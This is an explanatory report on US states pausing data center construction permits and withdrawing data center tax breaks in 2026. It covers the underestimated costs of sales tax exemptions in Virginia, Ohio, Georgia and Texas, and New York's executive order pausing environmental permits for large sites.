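# State Pauses on Data Center Construction and Withdrawals of Data Center Tax Breaks in the United States

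## Data centers, state powers and the tax breaks in dispute

In 2026, several US states that had competed for years to attract data centers moved to pause their construction or stop granting them new tax breaks. A data center is a building full of computer servers, with the power and cooling equipment that keeps them running. The growth of artificial intelligence (AI) has made these buildings more numerous and much larger. Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium on construction, which the governor vetoed in April. In July, New York's governor halted state environmental permits for large sites. Other states, including Ohio and Illinois, still allowed construction but stopped granting new tax breaks. Leddy (2026), in *Multistate Monitor*, attributed the retreat from tax breaks to concern about the electricity grid, utility bills and the environment, and noted that legislators had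 also begun to ask whether the breaks cost their states more revenue than they brought in. Kentucky, by contrast, created a tax exemption in 2024 and widened it in 2025.

### Servers, megawatts and AI

A large company may run its own data center, while smaller organizations more often rent space or equipment in a "colocation" center owned by someone else. Roughly half of a data center's electricity goes to the computing equipment, according to *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid*, a Congressional Research Service primer (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026). Cooling the equipment, which gives off heat as it runs, takes about another 40%.

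Regulators and developers usually describe a data center's size by the most electricity it can draw at one time, in megawatts (MW). A megawatt is a rate of use, so a site that draws 100 MW for an hour uses 100 megawatt-hours. The South Dakota Legislative Research Council's *Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) equates 100 MW with the needs of about 80,000 American households. At that ratio, a 635 MW project proposed near Massena, in northern New York, could draw as much power as about half a million homes. The Rockefeller Institute of Government (2026), a policy research center in Albany, also lists plans for 300 MW in Tonawanda, near Buffalo, and 180 MW in Albany itself.

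In the 1950s, data centers were smaller and held the mainframe computers on which governments, universities and large corporations processed census data, scientific calculations and financial transactions. By the 2000s they supported cloud computing, in which customers rent computing power over the internet. Scott (2026), in *Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts*, ties the latest rise in demand to generative AI, along with cryptocurrency and cloud storage. AI affects size most directly, because training a large model and then running it for millions of users takes many thousands of processors, which companies put together in "hyperscale" data centers. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft control most of the world's hyperscale capacity.

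There is no agreed minimum size for a hyperscale data center. Lawson and colleagues use at least 5,000 servers and 10,000 square feet, and note that some sites cover a million square feet or more. The International Energy Agency uses 100 MW. Among the 14 state moratorium bills that the Rockefeller Institute of Government tabulated in June 2026, size thresholds ranged from 1 MW (as much power as 800 homes draw) in Virginia to 100 MW in Oklahoma, Minnesota, Vermont and Wisconsin, and several bills specified no size.

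Data centers used about 192 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 4.7% of the US total. A Department of Energy study projects that their share will be between 9.5% and 15.3% by 2030. The wide range suggests how uncertain the forecasts are, and some analysts think developers will never build much of what they have announced. Fifteen states accounted for 80% of data center electricity use in 2024, and Virginia was the only state where data centers used more than a fifth of all electricity.

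### Who decides what

A data center needs approval from several public bodies, usually starting with the city or county. *Data Center Zoning & Land Use Considerations*, from the construction trade association AGC, lists the local steps as a rezoning or special use permit where the land requires one, public hearings, and then approval of a site plan that covers matters including traffic, stormwater and noise. State legislatures have mostly left these decisions to local governments, according to North Dakota Legislative Council's *Other States' Regulations on Data Center Development* (2026), and much of the opposition has been local. By August 5, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction, according to Aton's *Coming to a county near you* (2026). *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026), an alert from the law firm McGuireWoods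 that same month, reported that more than 100 local governments had outright bans or restrictions.

Local governments get this power from the state, though, and the state can take some of it back. Fortune (2025) reported that West Virginia's lawmakers did so in 2025 by approving "microgrid" districts, which are exempt from local zoning and where data centers can buy electricity from standalone power plants. By contrast, a 2026 South Dakota law forbids the state from limiting local rules on data centers.

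State environmental agencies issue most of the air and water permits, including many required by federal laws such as the Clean Air Act. Air permits matter partly because large sites keep backup generators; the Massena plan has 316, all diesel. These agencies answer to the governor, so a governor can pause their permits without waiting for the legislature. The federal government has a smaller role. State and local governments typically decide where individual data centers can be built, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure*, although a wetland or a nuclear plant, for example, can bring in a federal agency. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, notes that a federal order meant to speed up data center permits leaves state permitting, zoning and utility rules in force.

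The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission oversees wholesale electricity sales and interstate transmission, while the states oversee retail sales and local distribution, according to the law firm Pillsbury. A state utility commission therefore approves the rates that households and businesses (ratepayers) pay, but those rates include wholesale and transmission costs that the commission does not set. In much of the country, auctions among power plants set the wholesale price. The largest grid operator, PJM, covers all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia, so ratepayers in a PJM state that stops data center construction may still pay for demand from data centers in neighboring states.

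The legislature and the governor control state taxes. Creating or repealing an exemption takes a law, but in many programs a state office approves each company's application, and there a governor can act alone. Governor Mike DeWine of Ohio did this when he announced that the state's Tax Credit Authority would stop considering new applications after its May meeting, according to the law firm Venable's *Data Center Tax Incentives Under Pressure as States Reassess Costs*. *States Began Scaling Back Expensive Subsidies for Data Centers* (2026), from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), a research group that wants the breaks repealed, calls such pauses less durable than legislation. Local governments have more control over property tax. Barrett and Greene note that 11 states offer a statewide property tax break for data centers, while Mississippi and Indiana, for instance, authorize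 municipalities to grant their own.

### How the tax breaks spread

States were offering data centers tax breaks long before the AI boom. An Associated Press analysis, reported in GigaLaw's *Governments Offer $1.5B in Tax Incentives for Data Center Projects* (2015), found that governments had extended nearly $1.5 billion to hundreds of projects over the preceding decade. By 2026, according to CBPP, Texas and Virginia were each giving up more than $1 billion in a single year. Many of the laws granting these breaks predate the AI boom, as Marketplace's *How states are competing in the data center gold rush* (2025) reported, and the boom then increased competition among states. Lawmakers expected investment, jobs and new tax revenue. Companies had a strong interest in encouraging lawmakers to offer the breaks. Andy Cvengros of JLL, a real estate firm with a data center practice, told Fortune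 that for the largest companies a state without incentives is "often a nonstarter."

The most common break is an exemption from sales and use tax, which lets a qualifying data center buy servers and other equipment without paying the state's tax on purchases. A property tax abatement lowers the recurring tax on land, buildings or equipment. Fourteen states exempt the electricity that qualifying data centers buy, and some arrange special utility rates. Other breaks include rebates and income tax credits. Illinois adds a credit worth 20% of construction workers' wages on projects in underserved areas.

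Of the 37 states with dedicated data center incentives, 32 require a minimum investment, ranging from $5 million to $500 million, according to Miller (2026) in *State Responses to Data Center Growth*, a presentation for the National Conference of State Legislatures. Kentucky varies its minimum by county population, from $25 million in smaller counties to $450 million in the largest. States typically grant the tax breaks for 10 to 20 years, Tax Notes (2023) reported, though some set no end date.

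How many states offer a break depends on what one counts:

- **At least 36** is the figure of Good Jobs First, a group critical of business subsidies, which beSpacific's *Cloudy Data, Costly Deals* reproduces. It covers states that exempt data center purchases from sales and use tax under laws written for the industry.
- **37** is Miller's count from February 2026 of states with dedicated data center incentives. Every one of them has at least a sales tax exemption.
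- **At least 38** is the North Dakota Legislative Council's figure from July 2026 for dedicated tax incentives, whether on sales or property. Jeff Cook of the accounting firm KPMG gave the same number in June for states with some type of incentive program.
- **40** is CBPP's count of states with any sort of subsidy, including special utility rates, property tax breaks and corporate income tax credits.

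Oregon has no sales tax, so the definitions behind the 36 and the 37 exclude it, yet it has long drawn data centers with generous property tax incentives, as The Corvallis Advocate's *In Effect, Gov. Kotek Just Put a Statewide Moratorium* (2026) explains. Counts of dedicated incentives also leave out older exemptions for business equipment in general, which data centers can sometimes use. CBPP calls all of these breaks subsidies, while the National Taxpayers Union defends the equipment exemptions as sound tax policy and rejects the word.

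### Construction moratoriums and incentive pauses

News reports and law firms use "moratorium" for two different policies. A construction moratorium temporarily halts the approvals needed to build new data centers, so a company cannot start work for which it still needs a permit. An incentive pause temporarily halts new tax breaks, but companies can still build wherever they can get permits, at a higher cost.

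A construction moratorium may not stop all data center projects. New York's Executive Order 62 suspends certain discretionary permits from the state's Department of Environmental Conservation for data centers that can use 50 MW or more. It can apply to approvals that were pending or incomplete on July 14, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026), so a smaller project, or one with its state permits already complete, can go ahead. The pause lasts until the state finishes an environmental review. The often-repeated figure of one year is Governor Kathy Hochul's estimate, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). The order did not change the state's sales tax exemption, but Hochul said she would seek separate legislation to repeal it for large data centers.

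Pauses on tax incentives are often called moratoriums too. The National Taxpayers Union calls Ohio's an "exemption moratorium," and Davis Wright Tremaine's *New Oregon Law Impacts Data Center Development Statewide* (2026) uses the word for a law that makes new data centers ineligible for property tax breaks in Oregon's enterprise zones. That law took effect on June 5, according to the timeline in Daily Tidings' *Oregon Governor Backs Local Data Center Pauses*. A company could still build a data center in Oregon that summer, but without the tax break.

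On September 8, Oregon Governor Tina Kotek told state agencies to pause work on requests to use state property for data centers, according to the Oregon Governor's Office's *Governor Kotek Pauses Work on Requests for State Land*. On October 9, she ordered environmental regulators to stop approving new air and water permits for data centers until the following July. OPB's *Gov. Kotek expands Oregon data center moratorium* (2026) used the word "moratorium" without qualification, although the Governor's Office had earlier said that the state lacked authority for a statewide moratorium. Kotek cannot forbid construction itself, but she can direct the agency whose permits a large project is likely to need. When she issued the October order, Amazon was waiting for an air permit for a hyperscale site in Boardman.

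Texas halted new data center connections to the grid pending an audit involving ERCOT, the operator of most of the Texas grid, McGuireWoods reported in August. The halt withholds grid power but does not block building permits or withdraw tax breaks.

### State actions in 2026

Several of these matters were unresolved in early December. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June had not yet reached Hochul's desk on December 3, according to Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*.

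| Date (2026) | State | Action | Kind of measure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Washington | New law ends the sales tax exemption for replacement servers and refurbished sites from July 1 | Narrower tax break | Venable |
| April 24 | Maine | Governor vetoes a moratorium on sites above 20 MW | Construction moratorium, vetoed | Rockefeller Institute of Government |
| May 27 | Ohio | Governor announces a halt to new sales tax exemptions | Incentive pause | Venable |
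| June 4 | New York | Legislature passes a one-year halt to permits for sites above 20 MW | Construction moratorium, awaiting the governor on December 3 | North Dakota Legislative Council; Dalban |
| June 5 | Illinois | Governor orders a halt to new incentive agreements from July 1 | Incentive pause | Venable |
| June 5 | Oregon | Law barring new data centers from enterprise-zone tax breaks takes effect | Incentive pause | Daily Tidings |
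| Mid-June | Arizona | Budget talks include a three-year halt to new sales tax exemption certificates | Incentive pause, under negotiation at that date | Venable |
| Mid-June | Virginia | House and Senate differ over ending the sales tax exemption early | Repeal, under negotiation at that date | Venable |
| July | Nebraska | Governor ends data centers' access to the main business incentive program | Incentive pause | Leddy |
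| July 14 | New York | Governor halts state environmental permits for sites of 50 MW or more | Construction moratorium | Davis Wright Tremaine |
| August 1 | Maine | Data centers that open from this date lose state tax breaks | Repeal | Leddy; CBPP |
| By August | Texas | State halts new data center grid connections pending an audit | Grid connection halt | McGuireWoods |
| September 8 | Oregon | Governor pauses the use of state property for data centers | State land pause | Oregon Governor's Office |
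| October 9 | Oregon | Governor halts new air and water permits until July 2027 | Construction moratorium in effect | The Corvallis Advocate |
| 2026 | Massachusetts | Governor holds off applications for the sales tax exemption | Incentive pause | Leddy |

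## How a sales tax exemption works and why its cost outran forecasts

In Loudoun County, Virginia, where state, regional and local sales taxes total 6%, a company that buys $100 million of servers would ordinarily owe $6 million in tax. Under the state's data center exemption, it owes nothing. When officials and news reports give the "cost" of an exemption, they usually mean this revenue forgone, the tax that governments would have collected on the same purchase. Repeal would probably raise less. The Ohio Department of Taxation's *Tax Expenditure Report* cautions that its figures for revenue forgone are not forecasts of the gain from repeal, partly because companies would change their behavior if they had to pay the tax.

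### Virginia's exemption, step by step

Virginia's legislature created its exemption in 2008. To use it, a data center operator first signs a memorandum of understanding with the Virginia Economic Development Partnership (VEDP), the state agency that recruits businesses. The memorandum commits the operator to minimum levels of investment and new jobs, normally $150 million and 50 jobs, but $70 million and 10 jobs in economically distressed areas.

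The operator can then buy qualifying equipment tax-free. According to the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026), this includes servers, routers and the software that runs them, along with chillers and backup generators. Software sold separately does not qualify, and neither do general building improvements and fixtures. Ohio's exemption also covers construction materials. Virginia's applies to an operator's tenants too, so a bank that rents space in a colocation center can install its own servers there without paying the tax.

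The same law exempts equipment that a company buys to "upgrade, supplement, or replace" what it bought at the start, so a data center keeps using the exemption long after it opens.

Each year the operator tells VEDP how many people it employs, how much it invested and how much tax it saved. The legislature extended this requirement to all participating companies in 2021. Before that, VEDP collected data only from companies still in their initial performance period, and the state did not know how much older data centers were spending on new equipment. Neither VEDP nor the tax department independently verifies the figures companies report.

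The exemption ends in 2035 for most companies. Under a 2023 law, a company that invests $35 billion and creates 1,000 jobs can keep it until 2040, and one that invests $100 billion and creates 2,500 jobs can keep it until 2050. Few companies could meet either condition. The operators that reported to VEDP invested a combined $48.6 billion in the fiscal year that ended in June 2025. In 2026, Virginia's Senate Democrats tried to end the exemption early, which held up the state budget for months.

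### Why the cost grows without a new vote

A legislature has to approve direct spending in each budget, but it approves a sales tax exemption only once, and the revenue lost then depends on how much companies buy. LeRoy and Tarczynska (2025), in *Cloudy With a Loss of Spending Control*, a study for Good Jobs First, found that no state limited how much tax a single data center or company could avoid, or how much revenue the state could forgo in a year. In six states the exemption had no end date.

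Qualifying has also become easier, although the rules have mostly stayed the same. LeRoy and Tarczynska point out that many states set their minimums when data centers were much smaller, so nearly every new one now meets them. In Virginia, for example, the 56 operators that claimed the exemption in fiscal 2025 bought an average of $592 million of exempt equipment that year, almost four times the state's standard minimum for a whole project.

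Most of the money in a data center goes into the equipment. In fiscal 2025, Virginia's operators reported $33.2 billion of exempt equipment and software, against $10.4 billion for buildings and $3.9 billion for land and site work. An exemption that leaves out the building can still cover about two-thirds of the investment. AI increases exempt spending because the graphics processors used for it cost more than conventional processors and require more cooling and backup power equipment, much of which is also exempt.

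Companies replace servers much more often than the buildings that house them. VEDP's research found that the industry's rule of thumb is still to replace servers every five years, although more companies are keeping equipment longer. LeRoy and Tarczynska put the range at two to five years. Suppose a company fills a Loudoun County data center with $1 billion of servers in 2025 and replaces them every five years at the same price. It saves $60 million in sales tax on the first set. If it qualifies for the extension to 2050, it will have bought five sets by 2045 and saved $300 million, without putting up another building or seeking a new exemption.

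The total that operators report saving in Virginia has grown faster each year. It was $673.5 million in fiscal 2022, $903.5 million in 2023, $1,292.5 million in 2024 and $1,941.4 million in 2025, with annual increases of 34%, 43% and 50%. In 2025 the number of companies claiming the exemption rose by only 17%, from 48 to 56, while the average company's exempt purchases rose by 31%. Replacing old equipment has probably contributed little to the growth so far. VEDP has only four years of data in the current form, less than one full replacement cycle, and much of the equipment bought in 2025 will not need replacing until about 2030.

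### Different totals for the same Virginia exemption

In May 2026, Fortune carried an Associated Press report that put Virginia's exemption at roughly $1.6 billion a year, without explaining the difference from the tax department's $1.94 billion. The lower figure most likely leaves out the 1% sales tax that goes to cities and counties, which the tax department includes in its total of what companies save. On $33.2 billion of purchases, that 1% comes to $332 million, and subtracting it leaves $1.61 billion.

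Even $1.61 billion would include the regional taxes that some parts of Virginia add. A 2024 legislative audit that LeRoy and Tarczynska cite separated the state's own loss from the rest. It found that the exemption reduced tax revenue by $928.6 million in fiscal 2023, including $683 million, or 74%, in state revenue. If the state's share were the same in 2025, its loss would be about $1.4 billion.

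Some of the gaps are too large for this explanation. Virginia's audited financial report listed $732.8 million of state revenue forgone in fiscal 2024, only 57% of what companies told VEDP they had saved that year. Estimates for fiscal 2022 vary even more. The state's annual evaluation of its economic development incentives first put the cost at $81 million. The next year's evaluation, which used a different method, raised that figure to $411 million. Companies reported saving $673.5 million.

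### How Ohio's forecast missed by $1.4 billion

Ohio's exemption works much like Virginia's. A company that plans to spend at least $100 million applies to the state's Tax Credit Authority, which can waive some or all of the 5.75% state sales tax, along with county and transit taxes. Under *Section 122.175* of the Ohio Revised Code, an eligible project can include replacing or repairing equipment. Mihalik (2026), the director of Ohio's Department of Development, told a legislative committee that the state had agreements with 18 companies. Early agreements often waived the whole tax for up to 40 years, while recent ones have generally waived half of it for 10 to 15 years.

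In November 2024, the tax department forecast that the state would forgo $135.8 million in 2025. In May 2026 it released the actual figure, $1,568.7 million, as CBS News' *Ohio data center tax break cost $1.4 billion more than expected* reported. Governor Mike DeWine paused new exemptions soon afterward. In his announcement, which Peak of Ohio's *Governor DeWine announces pause of data center tax exemption* printed in full, he said that data centers with exemptions had reported $27.2 billion of capital investment in 2025. Multiplying that by the state tax rate gives nearly the same cost:

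$27.2 billion × 5.75% = $1.564 billion

However, the close match may not mean much. News 5 Cleveland had already published the $27.2 billion figure, which it calculated from the cost and the tax rate. If DeWine's office did the same, the calculation only reproduces the number it started from. A separate count of investment would probably not match so closely, because it would normally include land and other things that carry no sales tax, and because some companies get only 50% to 75% off. The tax they avoid should therefore be less than 5.75% of what they invest. The tax department's own figure, which it describes as a calculated actual, is better evidence of the cost.

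The forecast was wrong in two ways. First, it started too low. The department estimated a cost of $130.4 million for fiscal 2024, which had already ended when it published the forecast. The actual cost in 2024 was $554.9 million. (The forecasts are for fiscal years and the later figures appear to be for calendar years, but a six-month difference cannot account for a fourfold gap.) Second, the department expected the cost to grow about 4% a year, to $148 million in fiscal 2027, but it nearly tripled in a single year.

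The second mistake, assuming 4% growth, caused more of the error. If the department had started from the true figure for 2024 and still assumed 4% growth, it would have forecast about $578 million for 2025. That would have reduced the error by about $440 million, but the forecast would still have been almost $1 billion too low.

In calling for repeal, State Senator Kent Smith said the department had relied on historical data, according to an Ohio Senate press release. That data was a poor basis for forecasts because data centers were far smaller in 2016, the exemption's first year of use, when it cost $4.4 million. Department spokesperson Andrea Lannom told News 5 Cleveland that the estimates used the best data and growth forecasts available at the time, and that the industry had grown significantly since.

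CBS News reported that confidentiality also hampered the estimates. Fewer than 10 companies claimed the exemption before 2024, so the department will not publish totals for those years. But that restriction does not obviously stop its own analysts from using the tax returns, and the department listed its internal data among the sources for the forecast. Secrecy more clearly made it hard for outsiders to show that the forecast was too low. Zach Schiller, an economist at the research group Policy Matters Ohio, had long argued that it was.

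The agency that arranges the agreements also underestimated the cost. The Department of Development put the sales tax breaks it had committed to all 18 companies at $2.3 billion, according to a spreadsheet that two Democratic legislators gave to Signal Ohio. Some of the agreements run as late as 2058, yet the state gave up $2.1 billion in 2024 and 2025 alone. The department warned in the spreadsheet that final costs could be "significantly higher" because the exemption has no cap. A department spokesman said that companies sometimes invest more than they first planned, which enlarges their exemption, and that building and equipping large sites has become more expensive.

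Because those agreements remain in force, the cost could keep rising even while the state accepts no new applications. The $1.57 billion is only the state's share. Ohio's counties and transit authorities gave up another $166.8 million in 2024. Signal Akron reported a combined state and local cost of $2 billion for 2025, which would put the local loss at about $430 million.

In 2025, legislators voted to end the exemption to help pay for an income tax cut, but DeWine vetoed the repeal. Legislators had been relying on the tax department's low published forecast, which put the exemption's cost to the state at about $290 million over the next two fiscal years combined.

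### Georgia and Texas revise their estimates

Georgia underestimated the cost by more, and over a shorter period. In May 2025, the state expected to forgo $327 million in fiscal 2026, which began that July. By February 2026, its budget office had raised the estimate to $2.5 billion, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia’s sales tax breaks for data centers tally more than $2.5 billion* (2026). The office also found that the exemption had cost more than $1 billion in fiscal 2025. In April 2025, LeRoy and Tarczynska had found an official estimate of $296 million for that year.

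Georgia's total combines two exemptions, one for large data centers and another for bulk purchases of computer equipment. University of Georgia researchers expect the data center exemption to cost more than $700 million a year from 2027, far less than the budget office's figure for both exemptions. Either the equipment exemption accounts for most of the total, or the two estimates use different assumptions.

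The $2.5 billion includes local taxes. AutoInformed's reprint of a mid-2026 Good Jobs First release puts the projected local loss at $1.1 billion in 2026 and $1.4 billion in 2027. Cities, counties and school districts do not vote on the exemption. When a state certifies a data center, the exemption typically covers local sales tax as well as the state's.

In February 2023, the Texas comptroller's office estimated that the state's exemption would cost about $130 million in fiscal 2025. The cost had already passed $150 million in 2023. In January 2025, the office raised its estimate for fiscal 2025 to $1 billion and projected a cost of $1.7 billion in 2030 and $9 billion in total from 2025 to 2030.

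As in Ohio, the early costs of Texas's exemption gave little indication of how much it would later cost. Cobler and Mahajan (2026), in *Texas losing a billion dollars a year on data center tax break*, report that the exemption cost between $5 million and $30 million a year from 2014 to 2022, and at least $1.3 billion in 2026. The comptroller has raised the projected cost for the two-year budget covering 2027 and 2028 from about $180 million to $3.2 billion. Cobler and Mahajan think even that is probably far too low, given how many data centers are under construction.

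| State and period | Earlier estimate | Later figure | Basis of the later figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio, 2025 | $135.8 million (November 2024) | $1,568.7 million (May 2026) | Actual cost, state tax only | Ohio Department of Taxation; CBS News |
| Georgia, fiscal 2026 | $327 million (May 2025) | $2.5 billion (February 2026) | Projection, state and local tax | The Atlanta Journal-Constitution |
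| Texas, fiscal 2025 | $130 million (February 2023) | $1 billion (January 2025) | Projection | LeRoy and Tarczynska |
| Texas, 2027 and 2028 combined | About $180 million (2023) | $3.2 billion (reported April 2026) | Projection | Cobler and Mahajan |
| Virginia, fiscal 2022 | $81 million | $411 million, one year later | State estimate after a change of method | LeRoy and Tarczynska |

Only Ohio's later figure is an actual cost. The later figures for Georgia and Texas are new projections. Forecasts so far have all been too low, but costs could fall below these new projections if companies delay or cancel data centers, as some analysts expect.

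### States that do not publish the cost

Ohio, Georgia, Texas and Virginia publish figures that others can check. In April 2026, Good Jobs First found that 14 other states did not disclose how much revenue they lose to data center tax breaks, up from 12 in its count a year earlier. States Newsroom's *Many states don’t report losses from data center tax breaks, study says* (2026) lists the 14 as Alabama, Arkansas, Idaho, Indiana, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Mississippi, Missouri, North Carolina, North Dakota, Oklahoma, South Carolina and Utah.

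Some of these states have released some figures. Iowa publishes them only every five years, and in April 2025 its latest figure was about $150 million for 2020, before the AI boom. Indiana has since disclosed that its sales tax exemption had cost $655 million as of 2025. Good Jobs First still counted 14 states as failing to disclose in mid-2026, because its test is whether a state publishes comprehensive figures every year.

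Other states have disclosed less as costs rose. South Carolina dropped data centers from its report on tax breaks starting with the fiscal 2024 edition, according to WRHI (2026), a local radio station. In Illinois, companies reported saving $10 million in 2020 and $371 million in 2023. The number of exempt projects rose from six to 27 between 2020 and 2024, but the state stopped giving a yearly revenue loss in its annual report on the program in fiscal 2023, Fortune reported.

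Good Jobs First argues that most of the states that publish nothing are breaking an accounting rule. The Governmental Accounting Standards Board, a private body that sets financial reporting standards for state and local governments, issued Statement No. 77 in 2015. The statement requires a government to disclose each year, in a note to its financial report, how much revenue it gives up through tax abatements. It defines an abatement as an agreement in which a government forgoes tax and a company promises to do something of public benefit, such as investing or hiring.

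Whether a data center exemption fits that definition depends on how the state grants it. Virginia's fits well because each operator signs a memorandum with specific commitments. An exemption fits less clearly where a company qualifies just by meeting conditions in the tax code, since there may be no agreement to disclose. Good Jobs First holds that data center exemptions in general meet the definition.

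States that withhold their totals usually cite taxpayer confidentiality. South Carolina's revenue department said that so few companies qualify that it could not legally publish even a combined figure. Good Jobs First replied that one statewide total contains no information about any single company. That is not quite true when one company receives most of the benefit. Indiana released its information even though Amazon received more than 83% of the benefit from the state's exemption in 2025, so the statewide total came close to revealing Amazon's tax savings.

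Some state governments do not have the figures. LeRoy and Tarczynska found that some legislatures never required companies to report their savings or assigned an agency to collect the data. Estimates appear only when someone asks for them. A Wisconsin state senator requested one from the state's Legislative Fiscal Bureau, which projected that four planned data centers would cost the state $1.5 billion in sales tax during construction and $269 million a year afterward.

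## New York's pause on permits for large data centers

New York Governor Kathy Hochul has paused state environmental permits for large data centers by signing Executive Order 62 on July 14, 2026. She also wants the legislature to end the state's sales tax break for the largest data centers.

### Which projects have to wait

The order covers the construction or expansion of any data center that can use 50 MW or more, unless its main purpose is manufacturing, education, medical care or certain kinds of research. For these projects, the Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC) must stop work on discretionary permits, which officials can deny or condition after weighing a project's effects. By contrast, officials must issue a "ministerial" permit to anyone who meets fixed requirements. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine lists wetland, air, water and stormwater permits among those the order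 may delay.

Applications that DEC had deemed complete before July 14 go ahead under the old rules. An application is complete when the company has supplied what the department needs to begin judging the project, so these projects still need approval. Incomplete and new applications have to wait.

The order does not affect local approvals. A town can still rezone land, approve a site plan or issue a building permit for a data center of any size, and a project that needs no discretionary state permit can be built during the pause. This is the main reason Davis Wright Tremaine's lawyers say New York does not have a blanket ban.

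Most very large sites probably can't take that route, because their backup generators often need a state air permit. In *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, an alert for owners and contractors, Kosek and Lee (2026) warned that the order "reaches further than its text first suggests."

Developers might also challenge the order in court. Davis Wright Tremaine asked whether a governor can suspend permit processing by executive action, and whether Hochul in effect wrote new regulations without the required formal process. Companies that had already spent heavily on a project might claim "vested rights," a legal protection against later changes in the rules.

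### The review that must end before permits resume

The pause lasts until the Department of Public Service, which regulates utilities together with the state's Public Service Commission, publishes a final "generic environmental impact statement." A generic statement examines a whole class of projects instead of a single one. This one is to cover the construction and operation of large data centers across the state, and possible changes to how they connect to the grid and who pays for the connections.

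The commission had already begun work on those connection rules. It opened a proceeding called Energize NY Development on February 12, according to Barclay Damon's *New York Public Service Commission Commences Proceeding to Address Interconnection Reforms* (2026), a month after Hochul announced the initiative in her annual address. Hochul's office said the proceeding would make data centers pay more for their energy or supply their own. In July she added the environmental review to it.

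On September 17 the commission found that its proposals could have significant environmental effects, a finding that requires a full review under state law. It also issued a draft scope, the list of subjects that the review will study. *New York data center review will examine utility costs* (2026), a report by the local news site FingerLakes1.com, lists groundwater, farmland, noise, odor, public health and effects on disadvantaged communities among the subjects. The review must also compare alternatives, including taking no action. At the end of October, more than three months into the pause, the scope was still a draft. After the commission settles the scope, the state has to prepare the impact statement and take public comments on it before publishing a final version.

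Hochul's press release said the review would take "up to a year," which would end the pause by July 2027 (reprinted in Orleans Hub, *NY puts one-year moratorium on large-scale data centers*, 2026). The order itself gives no deadline. On the day Hochul signed the order, Phillips Lytle (2026), a law firm with a data center practice, pointed out this mismatch and expected it to cause uncertainty among developers.

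A year may not be enough for the study. New York's legislature allowed 18 months for a similar one in the data center bill it wrote in June. Fifty-six legislators asked on October 16 for a 120-day comment period on the draft scope alone, with five public hearings. That would keep comments open until mid-January, six months after the order. State Senator Liz Krueger, one of the two lawmakers who led the request, argued that residents may not realize how much depends on a technical proceeding about large electricity loads.

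The pause could also end before the state has new rules in place. The press release said permits would resume once the state "finalizes these standards," but Hodgson Russ' *New York State Issues Data Center Community Investment Framework Policy Outline* explains that, under the order, the final impact statement ends the pause. The commission might still be deciding then how to divide connection costs.

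### The order's other deadlines

Hochul gave the state's economic development agency, Empire State Development, 60 days to write guidance for local governments that negotiate with data center developers. The deadline fell on Saturday, September 12, and the agency released the guidance the following Tuesday. It recommends that communities ask for at least $1 million in local investment for every megawatt of a data center's power demand, according to Ward (2026), in *New York proposes $1 million per megawatt community investment for data centers*. For the 635 MW project near Massena, that would come to $635 million. Empire State Development's president, Hope Knight, said communities needed shared standards partly because data centers "are not major local job generators."

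The money could pay for infrastructure or child care, or go directly to the community. Morales (2026) reported in *New York State recommends demanding AI data centers pay $1 million* that the proposal could bring New York towns more than $9 billion. According to Morales, the guidance also advises towns to plan for maintenance costs and for a company abandoning its site. But the framework is voluntary, as *New York urges $1 million community investment per data center megawatt* (2026) notes, so towns can settle for less and developers can refuse to pay.

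Hochul also told the Department of Public Service to consider a "New York Grid Acceleration Fund," which would require data centers to invest in the state's aging grid. The fund could buy new clean energy and run an insurance pool, which developers might have to pay into in case a utility prepares for a data center that never arrives. The department is also to consider making data centers pay for their own new clean power plants. Hochul's announcement set no date for a decision on these proposals.

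Thompson Hine's *New York Hits Pause on Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) reports that the department had 60 days to start examining how connecting large data centers affects local distribution systems. The department must then hold a technical conference and publish a white paper with a comprehensive proposal. DEC has a year to report on whether its rules for withdrawing water from rivers, lakes and aquifers need to change to reflect demand from data centers and other large users.

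| Task | Agency | Due | Status in early December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begin examining grid connections | Department of Public Service | September 12, 2026 | Under way in the proceeding opened in February; draft scope issued September 17 | Thompson Hine |
| Community investment guidance | Empire State Development | September 12, 2026 | Released September 15 | Ward |
| Technical conference on large connections | Department of Public Service | December 31, 2026 | Not yet due | Davis Wright Tremaine |
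| White paper on large connections | Department of Public Service | February 12, 2027 | Not yet due | Davis Wright Tremaine |
| Report on water withdrawal rules | DEC | July 2027 | Not yet due | Phillips Lytle |
| Final environmental impact statement | Department of Public Service | No deadline | In preparation | Davis Wright Tremaine |
| Grid fund | Department of Public Service | No date announced | A proposal to consider | Orleans Hub |

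### Hochul's reasons and the connection queue

At the signing, Hochul said that "progress shouldn't arrive with a higher utility bill" and also mentioned water supplies and noise (King, 2026, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*). The order focuses mainly on electricity costs. Its stated policy is that ordinary New Yorkers should not have to pay for grid upgrades that serve very large users, although people dispute how much data centers raise other customers' bills.

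To show the scale of the problem, the order cites the queue of customers asking to connect to the state's high-voltage grid, which the New York Independent System Operator runs. In May 2026, data centers in the queue were requesting nearly 12 gigawatts, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). Requests for more than 8 of those gigawatts had entered the queue in 2025. If 100 megawatts supplies 80,000 homes, 12 gigawatts would supply 9.6 million homes, more than the state has.

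Companies will probably not build all of it. A place in the queue is only a request, and a developer can ask for more power than it uses or drop the project. The plans for Massena, Tonawanda and Albany, three of the state's best-known proposals, total only 1.1 gigawatts. Hochul's idea of an insurance pool is based on the assumption that some of the demand is speculative. The queue is better evidence of how fast developers' interest has grown than of how much electricity data centers will need.

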